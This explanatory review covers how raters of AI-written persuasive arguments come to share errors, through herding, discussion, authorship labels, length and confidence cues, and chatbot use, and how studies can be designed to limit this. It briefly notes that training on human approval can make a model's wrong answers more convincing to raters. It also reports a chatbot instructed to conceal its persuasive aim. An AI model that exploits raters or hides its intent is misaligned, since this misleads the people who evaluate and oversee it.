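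Early choices can also affect the outcome by limiting which options later people can choose. In another condition of van de Rijt's experiment, people could choose only between the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer chose it automatically. Two of the seven choices then locked in on the worse option. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting mistakes in markets and culture come mainly from such limits on what people encounter, rather than from an urge to imitate. This fits the Music Lab results, where effects were stronger when the website listed songs by popularity.

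The two sides also set different standards for recovery. Van de Rijt considers a crowd to have recovered if the better option ends up ahead, even if its lead is the wrong size. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of downloads, which can vary widely between worlds even if the ranking does not. Van de Rijt's standard is enough for researchers who only want to know which of two models writes better arguments, but not for those who report an average score or the size of a lead.

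Kontalexi and colleagues add a condition that experiments on choices between two options do not test. Even when early errors no longer affect a crowd's score, the crowd can settle on the wrong one if people who like an argument are harder to influence than those who do not. To check for this, researchers would need to know how people rated an argument alone and how far they changed their ratings after seeing an average.

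None of these studies asked people to rate persuasive AI output. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), AI agents chose scientific papers. A paper's early lead of 10 percentage points in one community later shrank to about 3 points there. Recovery is harder for persuasive writing than it was for the tainted wine, because persuasiveness has no correct answer and two drafts of the same argument may be almost equally good.

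Tests of AI persuasion may also have too few raters for later ratings to correct a skewed start. If an option in van de Rijt's experiment began with 120 planted votes against 8, the first 100 people split evenly and 40 per cent of the people after them chose it, the totals would draw level after about 660 people. A less extreme start would need fewer, but Breum and colleagues collected only ten judgements for each pair of AI-written arguments. If those ten workers had seen one another's choices, the later ones would have had little chance to correct the first two or three.

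## Does discussion make a panel's verdict better or worse?

Panel members who talk to one another learn more than they would from a vote count or a running average. One may point out that an argument rests on a single weak survey, which gives the others a good reason to lower their scores. They may also lower their scores because the speaker sounds confident. Researchers have mostly studied such discussions using questions of fact, such as the height of a building, because they can check whether talking brought the group's answer closer to the truth.

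### Closer together, but no more accurate

The best-known evidence that contact between raters can make a panel's verdict worse comes from an experiment in which the participants did not talk to each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40 per cent of the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's answers for two others, and nothing for the remaining two.

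When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. Yet the students' confidence rose more on questions where they saw others' answers than on questions where they did not.

A simple identity helps to explain this result. If the group's answer is the average of its members' answers, then

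squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

Suppose four people rate an argument from 0 to 100, and its average latent rating in the population is 60.

| | Ratings | Average | Members' squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 40, 50, 80, 90 | 65 | 450 | 425 | 25 |
| After contact | 61, 63, 67, 69 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 25 |

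Each person's rating is now much closer to 60, but their average is off by the same amount as before. Anyone reading the later ratings would also conclude that 60 was too low, since all four are above it.

The identity also shows that contact can make individuals more accurate even when it doesn't improve the group's answer. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data in which individual error fell. He argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect a modest improvement in the group's answer.

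The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but this may have been due to the particular questions asked. The true number of murders was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. Most people had guessed too low, so seeing the inflated average moved their guesses toward the true number. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't include such extreme outliers, so a panel would be unlikely to benefit in the same way.

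### Networks with and without a central member

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) challenged the view that a group's members must judge independently for the group to be accurate. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. In networks of 40 people, 1,040 participants saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own answer twice. The other 320 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

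In 13 of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. The spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell by 10 per cent and that of its median by 12 per cent. Neither error fell significantly when people revised alone.

Becker attributes the gain to a difference in stubbornness. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, even after he accounted for how far they had started from their neighbours' average, and this gave them more influence over the group. In the model by Kontalexi and colleagues, a score likewise drifts towards the opinions of people who are hard to influence. Stubborn people helped in the estimation task because they tended to be right, but on a panel rating political arguments they may just be the people with the strongest political views.

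In another 13 networks, one person had many more connections than anyone else. The error of the average fell by 43 per cent when that person's first answer would pull the average towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it would pull the average away. Because the central person was chosen at random, these networks showed no reliable improvement overall.

The gain in networks of equals is also less certain than the 2017 result suggests. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) had 100 groups of 20 people exchange numerical estimates. The average estimate became more accurate in only 45 groups, a result statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Groups still tended to improve when their more accurate members revised less, but accurate people did not reliably do so.

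### Several small debates against one large crowd

None of those people could explain their answers to one another, but participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people each answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Afterward, they answered all eight alone again.

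The 280 groups with complete data included 1,400 people. The average of only four group answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. A second try alone did not explain the improvement, because error fell by less than 3 per cent on questions the groups had not discussed.

Part of the gain from discussion may reflect a weak benchmark, because a few wild guesses can badly distort an average and even a short conversation may get rid of them. Navajas and colleagues removed only the most extreme answers before averaging. But the groups seem to have done more than discard outliers, because their answers also beat seven simple ways of combining the members' initial estimates, including the median.

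#### Why separate groups matter

One or two group answers did no better than the average of the individual answers from the 5 or 10 people in those groups. The advantage appeared with three or more groups, which suggests that keeping the groups separate mattered. Discussion made answers more alike within groups but more different between groups. Navajas and colleagues link this to group polarisation, in which a group's joint decision tends to be more extreme than its members' average opinion. For example, five people who privately give an argument an average of 3.8 out of 5 might agree on 4.5 after talking, while a more sceptical five might go from 2.2 to 1.6.

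Averaging across panels can cancel these shifts if the panels lean in different directions, but not if nearly all raters start with the same bias toward fluent prose, because discussion could then push every panel the same way.

Splitting raters into separate panels can raise the effective number of raters. Suppose discussion gives the errors of any two people in the same panel a correlation of 0.5, while errors in different panels remain unrelated. By the formula for the effective number of raters, a single panel of 20 is then equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent raters, while four panels of five are equivalent to about 6.7. Consistent with this, Navajas and colleagues found that combining people's revised answers gave 26 per cent less error on average when each person came from a different group than when the answers came from whole groups.

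#### Exchanging reasons instead of numbers

Two of the same researchers later helped test what makes such discussions work (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*). The team first repeated the experiment with 500 people in online chats. Groups of four again gave more accurate answers than the average of their members' first estimates.

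The researchers then randomly assigned half of 60 new groups to share and combine their initial estimates, and the other half to break the question into smaller parts. For example, a group could estimate a tower's height by comparing it with a building and multiplying the building's number of floors by the height of each floor. Groups that broke the question down had 0.26 standard deviations less error, a small difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

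In a third experiment, 160 people used the same method of breaking a question into parts, half of them in groups and half alone. Those in groups improved more, by 0.58 standard deviations. Discussion therefore seems to help more than just prompting people to think carefully, perhaps because one person can correct another's reasoning or supply a missing fact.

### When the most talkative person decides

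Unstructured discussion can also give one person too much influence. Alongside their number-exchange groups, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát had another 100 groups of 20 talk in a chatroom for three minutes. Discussion improved the average estimate in 54 per cent of these groups, a result that could again be due to chance.

Discussion helped in 69 per cent of groups where most members' first estimates lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but in only 40 per cent of groups where most lay on the other side. A group was also more likely to improve if its most talkative member had started on the same side of the average as the truth. But talkative members were hardly more accurate than anyone else (a correlation of 0.05), so whether their influence helped was largely a matter of luck.

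Suppose five panel members would privately rate an argument 50, 54, 58, 62 and 96, and the correct rating is 58. Their average is 64, which is 6 points too high. Suppose also that when they discuss the argument, the rating of the member who talks most counts for 40 per cent of the final score and the other four ratings count for 15 per cent each.

| Most talkative member's rating | Final score | Error |
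|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5 | 2.5 |
| 54 | 61.5 | 3.5 |
| 58 | 62.5 | 4.5 |
| 62 | 63.5 | 5.5 |
| 96 | 72.0 | 14.0 |

If each person is equally likely to talk most, discussion improves the score four times out of five. The average error is still 6 points, because the one bad outcome is so much worse. The main result that Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát report is a count of how many groups improved, and such a count can make discussion look more useful than it is.

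Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that dominant members do not explain their results, because members sent similar shares of the messages regardless of how accurate or confident they were. This rules out the possibility that the best-informed people did most of the talking, but it does not show that everyone contributed equally. If a random member of each group had sent 70 per cent of the messages and the other three had sent 10 per cent each, the average share would still be 25 per cent at every level of accuracy.

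These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Contact between members improves a verdict when the better-informed gain influence or when people exchange reasons that others can check. It makes the verdict worse when a member who is wrong gains influence for an unrelated reason, such as speaking first, talking most or having the most connections. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging separate answers worked better when members had similar skills, but discussion worked better in the long run when skills were mixed, because members learned whom to follow.

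Panels that rate persuasion seldom find out whether a message they liked changed anyone's mind, so they may rarely learn which members judge well. Members may also have little skill at judging, since Broockman and colleagues found that even experienced political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages work.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange of reasons while limiting the power of rank and volume. Applied to an AI-written argument, it would work as follows:

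1. Each rater privately scores the argument and writes down a reason.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary without names. It might give a median of 4 and a range from 2 to 5, with the main reasons for high and low scores.
3. Each rater reads the summary and privately revises or keeps their score.
4. The coordinator repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until the scores settle, and then takes the average or median.

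Raters can't interrupt one another, and they don't know whether an objection came from a professor or a student. But they still see the group's median and may move towards it without considering the reasons. The coordinator also has a good deal of power, because if the summary leaves out the best objection, the other raters won't learn of it.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát describe the exchange of numbers alone as equivalent to a computerised Delphi procedure. The average improved in 61 per cent of trials in the earlier experiments they reanalysed, but not reliably in their own. Those participants didn't see one another's reasons, and the reasons may be the more valuable part of the method. The experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues support that idea, but the members of their groups could question one another in a live chat. A written summary of reasons may not work as well, because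 a rater who doubts a reason has to wait a round for a reply.

### Panels that discuss persuasive text

All these experiments used questions with a correct numerical answer and measured accuracy by closeness to that answer. For a persuasive text, what counts as accurate depends on what the panel is supposed to judge.

Suppose an argument for a tax on sugary drinks cites a fall in obesity that never happened. Five panel members privately rate how convincing it is as 4, 4, 5, 4 and 2, an average of 3.8. The person who gave it a 2 knows about the error and tells the others, who lower their scores to 2, 2, 3 and 2, bringing the average down to 2.2. Discussion has helped if the panel's job is to judge whether the argument is sound. But if its job is to estimate how convincing the public would find it, 3.8 was probably the better answer, because most readers would not know about the error either.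 Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were likewise poor at telling when their partner had misled them.

Discussion could also spread one member's liking for an argument to the rest of the panel. That member may repeat the argument's best points and answer objections that the text left open, in effect becoming a second persuader. Song and colleagues found that three AI agents shifted opinions more than one agent did with the same arguments. Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be stronger for opinions than for facts, but did not test this.

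Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions where people choose between categories, as they do in pairwise comparisons. A panel that must agree on which of two texts is more persuasive resembles a jury, and its discussion may do little more than turn the majority on the first vote into a unanimous verdict. Suppose each of five members has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote would be right 68 per cent of the time. If the minority always gives way, the panel will be right just as often, but every verdict will look unanimous. When five independent raters all agree, they are right 88 per cent of the time, whereas a verdict that began as a 3–2 split is right only 60 per cent of the time. Discussion makes such a panel more accurate only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than right ones.

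The same caution applies to annotators who discuss their disagreements before settling on a rating. Their agreement afterwards will be high whether the discussion uncovered a real flaw or the more forceful annotator prevailed. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign some panels to discuss a set of AI-written texts and have the members of other panels rate the same texts alone, then measure how far each text changes the attitudes of people outside the panels. Discussion would be worthwhile if the panels that used it came closer than the others to ranking the texts by how much they changed attitudes.

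## What makes raters err together when they never see one another?

Raters who never meet can still make the same error if they respond to the same cue, such as a note that an AI wrote the text. Suppose such a cue lowers an argument's average score by 0.16 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of one point. With 100 raters, the standard error of the average is 0.10, so the bias from the cue is similar in size to the random error. With 10,000 raters, the standard error falls to 0.01, but the average is still 0.16 points too low.

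### Labels that name the author

Authorship labels are the easiest of these cues to study because researchers can change the label without changing the text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) did this with paid workers on Mechanical Turk. In the persuasion task, each worker read a topic and two paragraphs of similar length, one by a person and one by an AI, and chose the one that supported the argument better. Other workers compared introductions to encyclopaedia articles or summaries of news stories. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often workers chose the text a person had actually written.

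| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |

Without labels, workers guessing which persuasive paragraph a human wrote were wrong half the time. Correct labels raised the human paragraph's share of preferences by about 15 percentage points, and swapped labels cut it by about 17. The preference of "over 30%" in Zhu and colleagues' abstract is a relative increase, from 48.9% to 63.7%.

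Majority voting makes this kind of error worse. If the two paragraphs in every pair were equally good, and each worker had a 63.7 per cent chance of choosing the one labelled human, a majority of three independent workers would choose it 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99 per cent of the time.

A pairwise comparison can't show whether the word "human" attracts raters or the word "AI" puts them off. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, separated the two effects by showing each of 1,203 participants texts from only one kind of source. Ten professional writers at a consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 wrote short adverts and campaign messages, some alone and some using the other's draft. When participants knew nothing about the source, their average satisfaction was 5.29 out of 7 for the AI's texts and 4.93 for the professionals' texts. Knowing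 that a human expert had written a text raised satisfaction by 0.09 points and, for the campaign messages, how convincing people found them by 0.10. Knowing that an AI had written it lowered satisfaction by 0.05, which was not significant.

The evidence that people favour human authors is stronger than the evidence that they are not biased against AI. The p-value for the AI texts (0.35) implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.05, so the penalty for AI could be as large as the bonus for people. Either way, the labels reduced the AI's lead but did not reverse it.

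*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2024) also found a small shift. In the study, 142 young adults rated 30 anti-vaping messages, half of them tweets by people and half generated by Bloom, an early open language model. On a 5-point scale, the AI messages scored 0.13 points higher than the tweets without source labels and 0.02 points higher with them. When the same participants ranked the messages from best to worst, labels made no significant difference.

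In a second experiment with 183 adults, the pattern was almost the opposite. Labels barely changed the ratings of the AI messages but changed which five messages people picked as the best. People with average attitudes towards AI picked about 2.1 AI messages when they saw labels and 2.6 when they did not.

#### Why the effects differ in size

The effect on Mechanical Turk was much larger than these. If scores for each paragraph had a standard deviation of one point, the change in workers' choices would be equivalent to the labels adding about half a point to the human paragraph's lead, roughly five times the change in the first vaping experiment. One likely reason is that the workers had to pick one paragraph, and a label is an easy way to break the tie for someone who would give both a 4.

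Seeing human and AI text together may also affect how raters respond to an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. This fits the weak response to the AI label in Zhang and Gosline's experiment, where nobody saw a mixture. But the vaping experiments also mixed the two, so a mixture doesn't always produce a large effect.

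The penalty for AI-labelled text should mostly cancel out when raters compare two AI models under the same label, but not when AI competes with people, as in OpenAI's test on forum replies, unless the organisers hide who wrote what. Even then, some raters will guess who wrote each text, and many could make the same guess because they share a stereotype of how machines write.

Raters also differ in how they respond to a label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author given. Average ratings of creativity and enjoyment hardly changed, although people thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written. Such differences partly cancel out in a varied crowd, but raters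 drawn from one profession or one online forum may all be biased in the same direction.

### When the rating moves and the opinion does not

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured attitude change instead of asking readers to judge the text. In a preregistered experiment, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

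Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more), so the AI label could have reduced the messages' effect by nearly 3 points, or about 30 per cent. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Among participants who believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and just missed statistical significance. Both labels called the author an expert, which may have reassured people who would distrust a plain AI label.

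Their participants' ratings of how accurate the messages were didn't change significantly either. In a larger British experiment, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 adults an article about a universal basic income, made to look like a BBC News page. For half of them, a line at the end said that ChatGPT had produced it. This label did lower perceived accuracy, by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale, about the size of the cue in the example at the start of this section. It lowered support for the policy by only 0.022 points, which was not significant.

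An article's author is relevant when people rate its accuracy, especially if they haven't checked the facts. When people say whether they support a basic income, they are judging the policy rather than the article, and they may draw on long-held values and on facts they remember from the article regardless of who wrote it. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that support for a policy depends on more stable beliefs than a first reaction to an article does.

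Their experiment can't show that the label left the article's persuasive power intact. Everyone read an article and nobody stated their view beforehand, so the article may not have persuaded anyone, even without the label. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is a better test because its messages clearly changed opinions.

The label's effect on perceived accuracy may also have faded since Wang and colleagues ran their survey in mid-2024. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism, compared with about 0.24 points among the others. If familiarity explains the difference, the label should have less effect on raters who use chatbots every day.

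#### Knowing the purpose

By July 2026 most people could recognise a chatbot without being told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from that month in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

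A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and to hide that it was trying to persuade. In this group, both measures changed. The chatbot's effect on opinion fell to 6.3 points, and people rated the conversation as more manipulative.

This result suggests a problem for rating studies. Anyone asked to rate persuasiveness knows that the text is meant to persuade, so raters may all read it more guardedly than ordinary readers would, even without a label. The comparison is loose, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also learned of an instruction to conceal, which may have caused much of their reaction.

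#### Labels that did reduce persuasion

Some experiments have found that labels do weaken a message. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, showed 232 office workers emails in which one employee advised another. People wrote all the emails, but half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" under the signature. That note reduced belief change by 7.15 points out of 100. Participants were judging whether the other employee would follow the advice, so the label changed a prediction about someone else, which is closer to perceived persuasiveness than to attitude change. The label also mattered much less than the content, since strong arguments changed belief by 18.7 points more than weak ones.

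Images are a clearer exception. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the claims the pictures implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if a machine made it, but who or what wrote an argument doesn't change how good its reasons are.

Results conflict on whether a conversation is more persuasive when people think they are talking to a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study of 554 people in which talking with a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and more so when people thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which what people believed about their conversation partner made little difference.

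### Length, tone and order

Hiding the author from raters does not remove cues inside the text, the most visible of which is length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested model judges in several languages, also had people compare pairs of AI responses. They preferred the longer response most often in Hindi, where they chose it 85.6 per cent of the time when judging relevance. This is an extreme case, and it does not prove a bias, because a longer answer may contain more relevant material.

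*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. In its original pairs of AI-written texts, the better text was also the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time, so a rater who only compared lengths would have almost always chosen the better text. The human raters chose it 66.9 per cent of the time. Twelve of them later judged some pairs again with a new, longer text in place of the weaker one, but writing to a word count can also change a text's quality, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of length.

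Length can help make a text persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost much of its advantage when the researchers limited how much it could write. Raters who reward length are therefore wrong only if they give it more credit than its effect on people's views justifies, and researchers can't tell this from the ratings alone.

Confident wording has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely an AI's answers were to be right, while the researchers varied how sure the accompanying explanations sounded. Participants' confidence was lowest when the explanation said "I am not sure", higher when it said "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it sounded certain. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as probable if tone mattered as if it did not. Longer explanations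 also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is harder to isolate because editing a clumsy sentence often makes its point clearer too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote for one of two AI answers, warns that users may favour a long, confident or chatty answer even when the information is no better. It adds that a model which responds faster may seem more fluent or reliable. Raters who read a finished transcript instead of talking with the chatbot can't notice that speed.

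The same source warns of "prefix bias", in which the opening of a text has too much influence on the verdict. A rater who reads thirty arguments may settle on a score after two sentences, and others who skim will settle on the same score because they are influenced by the same opening.

The order of two texts can also affect ratings. In the blind test on Mechanical Turk, workers' choices were not spread evenly over the combinations of position and guessed author (chi-squared 28.4, p < 0.00001). Position, suspicion about the author or both could have caused this. Even a slight tendency to choose the first text can affect the result when two texts are close. If one rater in ten always chose the first text and the rest split evenly, the first text would win 55 per cent of the votes. If every rater saw the same model's text first, that model would get the whole benefit, so researchers usually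 randomise the order.

### Prior agreement

Raters may already agree or disagree with an argument's conclusion before they read it. Among Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, those who initially supported the policy less argued back more in their heads (a coefficient of −1.06, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.21 to −0.92). Initial opinions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between supporters and opponents could explain part of this. Still, this counterarguing is a plausible reason for opponents to score an argument lower.

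Raters' tendency to favour arguments they agree with does not bias the average if they hold the same mix of opinions as the population. But suppose supporters of a tax on sugary drinks rate an argument for it one point higher than opponents do, and the public is evenly divided. A crowd with 80 per cent supporters will rate the argument 0.3 points higher on average than the public would, however large the crowd is. This error largely cancels when raters compare two arguments for the tax, but it doubles when they compare an argument for the tax with one against it, if opponents rate the argument against it one point higher than supporters do.

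### When the text persuades its judge

Raters may already agree with a text's conclusion before the task begins, but a persuasive text can also bring them to agree as they read. A rater who accepts the conclusion halfway through may read the remaining reasons less critically and give the argument a high score for soundness. If the text affects most raters in the same way, their scores will match closely.

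Studies of factual answers show how raters can err together without seeing one another. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more likely to rely on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the response more highly and were less inclined to ask a follow-up question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they reached the wrong verdict. Asking raters how sure they are would therefore not reliably identify the ones the text had misled.

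As with panel discussions, this is an error only if raters have to judge whether the reasoning is sound, rather than how convincing the public would find it. The problem can also grow over time, because training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to raters.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A paid rater can also paste both texts into a chatbot and submit its answer. If many raters do this, the organisers pay for many people's judgements but get the chatbot's judgement repeated.

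Suppose a share q of n raters submit the same score from one chatbot, the rest judge independently, and all errors have equal variance. The variance of the average rating is then q² + (1 − q)/n times the variance of a single rating, and the effective number of raters is 1/(q² + (1 − q)/n).

| Share using the chatbot | Effective number, 100 raters | Effective number, 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
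| 10% | 53 | 92 |
| 30% | 10 | 11 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

With 30 per cent of raters using the chatbot, hiring 900 more people adds the equivalent of less than one independent rater. The real loss would probably be smaller, because raters use different chatbots and the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If the errors of the 30 chatbot users among 100 raters had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine models, the effective number of independent raters would be about 23. Chatbots also add their own biases to the ratings, such as the preference for the first of two responses that *PRIMEAPE* found in model judges.

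Chatbot ratings are hard to detect because a rating is only a click. Researchers can examine written summaries or reviews for signs of a machine, but a chatbot's 4 out of 5 looks exactly like a person's. The usual quality checks were designed to catch careless people. Zhu and colleagues discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds, which would catch someone clicking at random but not someone waiting for a chatbot to reply. A good chatbot would also pass the planted checks that Breum and colleagues used, and many chatbots can now read arguments displayed as images.

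## How should ratings be collected so that raters do not copy one another?

Researchers can design studies to prevent most copying between raters, but nearly every precaution has a drawback, such as making the study more expensive, slower or less like ordinary reading. Much of the evidence comes from ratings of AI-written stories, pupils' work and forum comments. It shows which procedures work, but their effects may be larger or smaller for persuasive arguments.

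### Experts or a crowd

Researchers first have to choose their raters. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared three English teachers with Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups rated short stories, some written by people and some by the early language model GPT-2, on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 4.38 and GPT-2's stories 3.73. The averages were closer among workers who saw only one kind of story, at 3.92 to 4.11 for the human stories, depending on the day, and 3.82 for GPT-2's. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers and $144 with the workers, so Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts whenever possible.

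Experts are less suitable as raters when the aim is to learn what the public finds convincing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by people and by prompted AI models. The trained readers favoured the human excerpts for writing quality by about eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts. A panel of trained readers would have misjudged the general readers' taste, even if its members agreed closely with one another.

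The trained readers agreed more than the general readers, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08, but adding raters can partly make up for low agreement. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two raters' scores, the average of six trained readers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.8, where 1 means that scores reflect only real differences between texts. Matching that reliability would take 46 general readers, rating separately.

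Experts are the better choice for judging whether an argument is sound. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that non-expert ratings often lead to mistaken claims that a model outperforms people. Researchers who want to measure both soundness and popular appeal can use both groups, but should report each group's average separately.

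### Scores or pairs

Raters differ in what they mean by a 3 out of 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, and most of the evidence suggests that it also makes raters more consistent. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 study of machine translation in which annotators took longer and agreed less when scoring translations than when ranking them. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging animated gestures were more reliable when comparing pairs than when rating, and took 25 seconds per judgement instead of 31.

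The time saved by comparing pairs may not carry over to text. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant saving in a test with eight people, partly because much of the time went to reading the captions. Reading takes even longer when each pair contains two arguments of several hundred words.

Comparing every possible pair quickly becomes impractical, because 50 arguments make 1,225 pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten times as many comparisons as items is usually enough. For 50 arguments that means 500 comparisons, with each argument appearing in 20 of them on average. Since each comparison involves reading two arguments, raters would do 1,000 readings, twice as many as if ten people scored each argument on a scale.

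About three-quarters of those data sets came from education, where raters often share a standard. Three taste tests (coffee, ice cream and pizza) had low reliability despite more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people like different things. People may also differ in what they find persuasive.

Kinnear and colleagues also checked reliability by splitting the raters into two random groups and correlating the two groups' scores. A high correlation shows that random error is small but, like other measures of agreement, does not rule out errors that both groups share.

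Some studies use software that picks each new pair to compare based on the results so far. Kinnear and colleagues found that this inflates estimates of reliability, which averaged 0.92 in such studies and 0.85 in others with similar numbers of comparisons. It also means that later raters see pairs chosen on the basis of early verdicts, even if nobody sees a tally. Choosing pairs at random avoids both problems.

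#### When both texts are weak

A forced choice between two arguments doesn't show how good the winner is. An argument that deserves 1.4 out of 5 may beat one that deserves 1.2 as often as a 4.4 beats a 4.2. Raters in *Style Over Substance* (2023), which compared AI answers to questions, could choose a tie, but a tie doesn't show whether both texts are good or both are bad.

Researchers can instead show raters two texts together and ask for a score for each. When Mechanical Turk workers saw human stories beside GPT-2's, they rated the human stories 3.49 for relevance to the prompt and GPT-2's 2.70. The difference was much less clear when other workers saw the stories separately, and GPT-2's stories then scored 3.44. A reader who comes across an argument online usually doesn't see a better one beside it, so side-by-side scores are more useful for ranking texts than for estimating how convincing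 each would be alone.

### What raters see

Separate sessions stop raters from hearing one another laugh or groan, as viewers in the British debate experiment could. Hiding the tally stops them from following the average. But visible votes can be useful. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compares independent and sequential voting on explanations in online courses, and suggests that herding helped learners find good explanations more efficiently. A rating study needs that help less because its organisers can give every text the same number of raters.

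Separate sessions can introduce differences in ratings. When Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task on three days with different workers, the same human-written stories scored 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46 for relevance. A model tested on the first day could therefore have scored a quarter point higher than an equally good model tested on the third. Researchers can avoid this by testing both models in every session.

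Each rater should also see the texts in a new random order. On websites that sort by votes, a popular item has both a higher vote count and a better position on the page. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) points out that this makes the effects of the two hard to separate. In a rating study, random order spreads the effects of fatigue and any advantage of coming first evenly across the texts. Randomizing takes almost no effort, though it does not make any one rater less sensitive to position.

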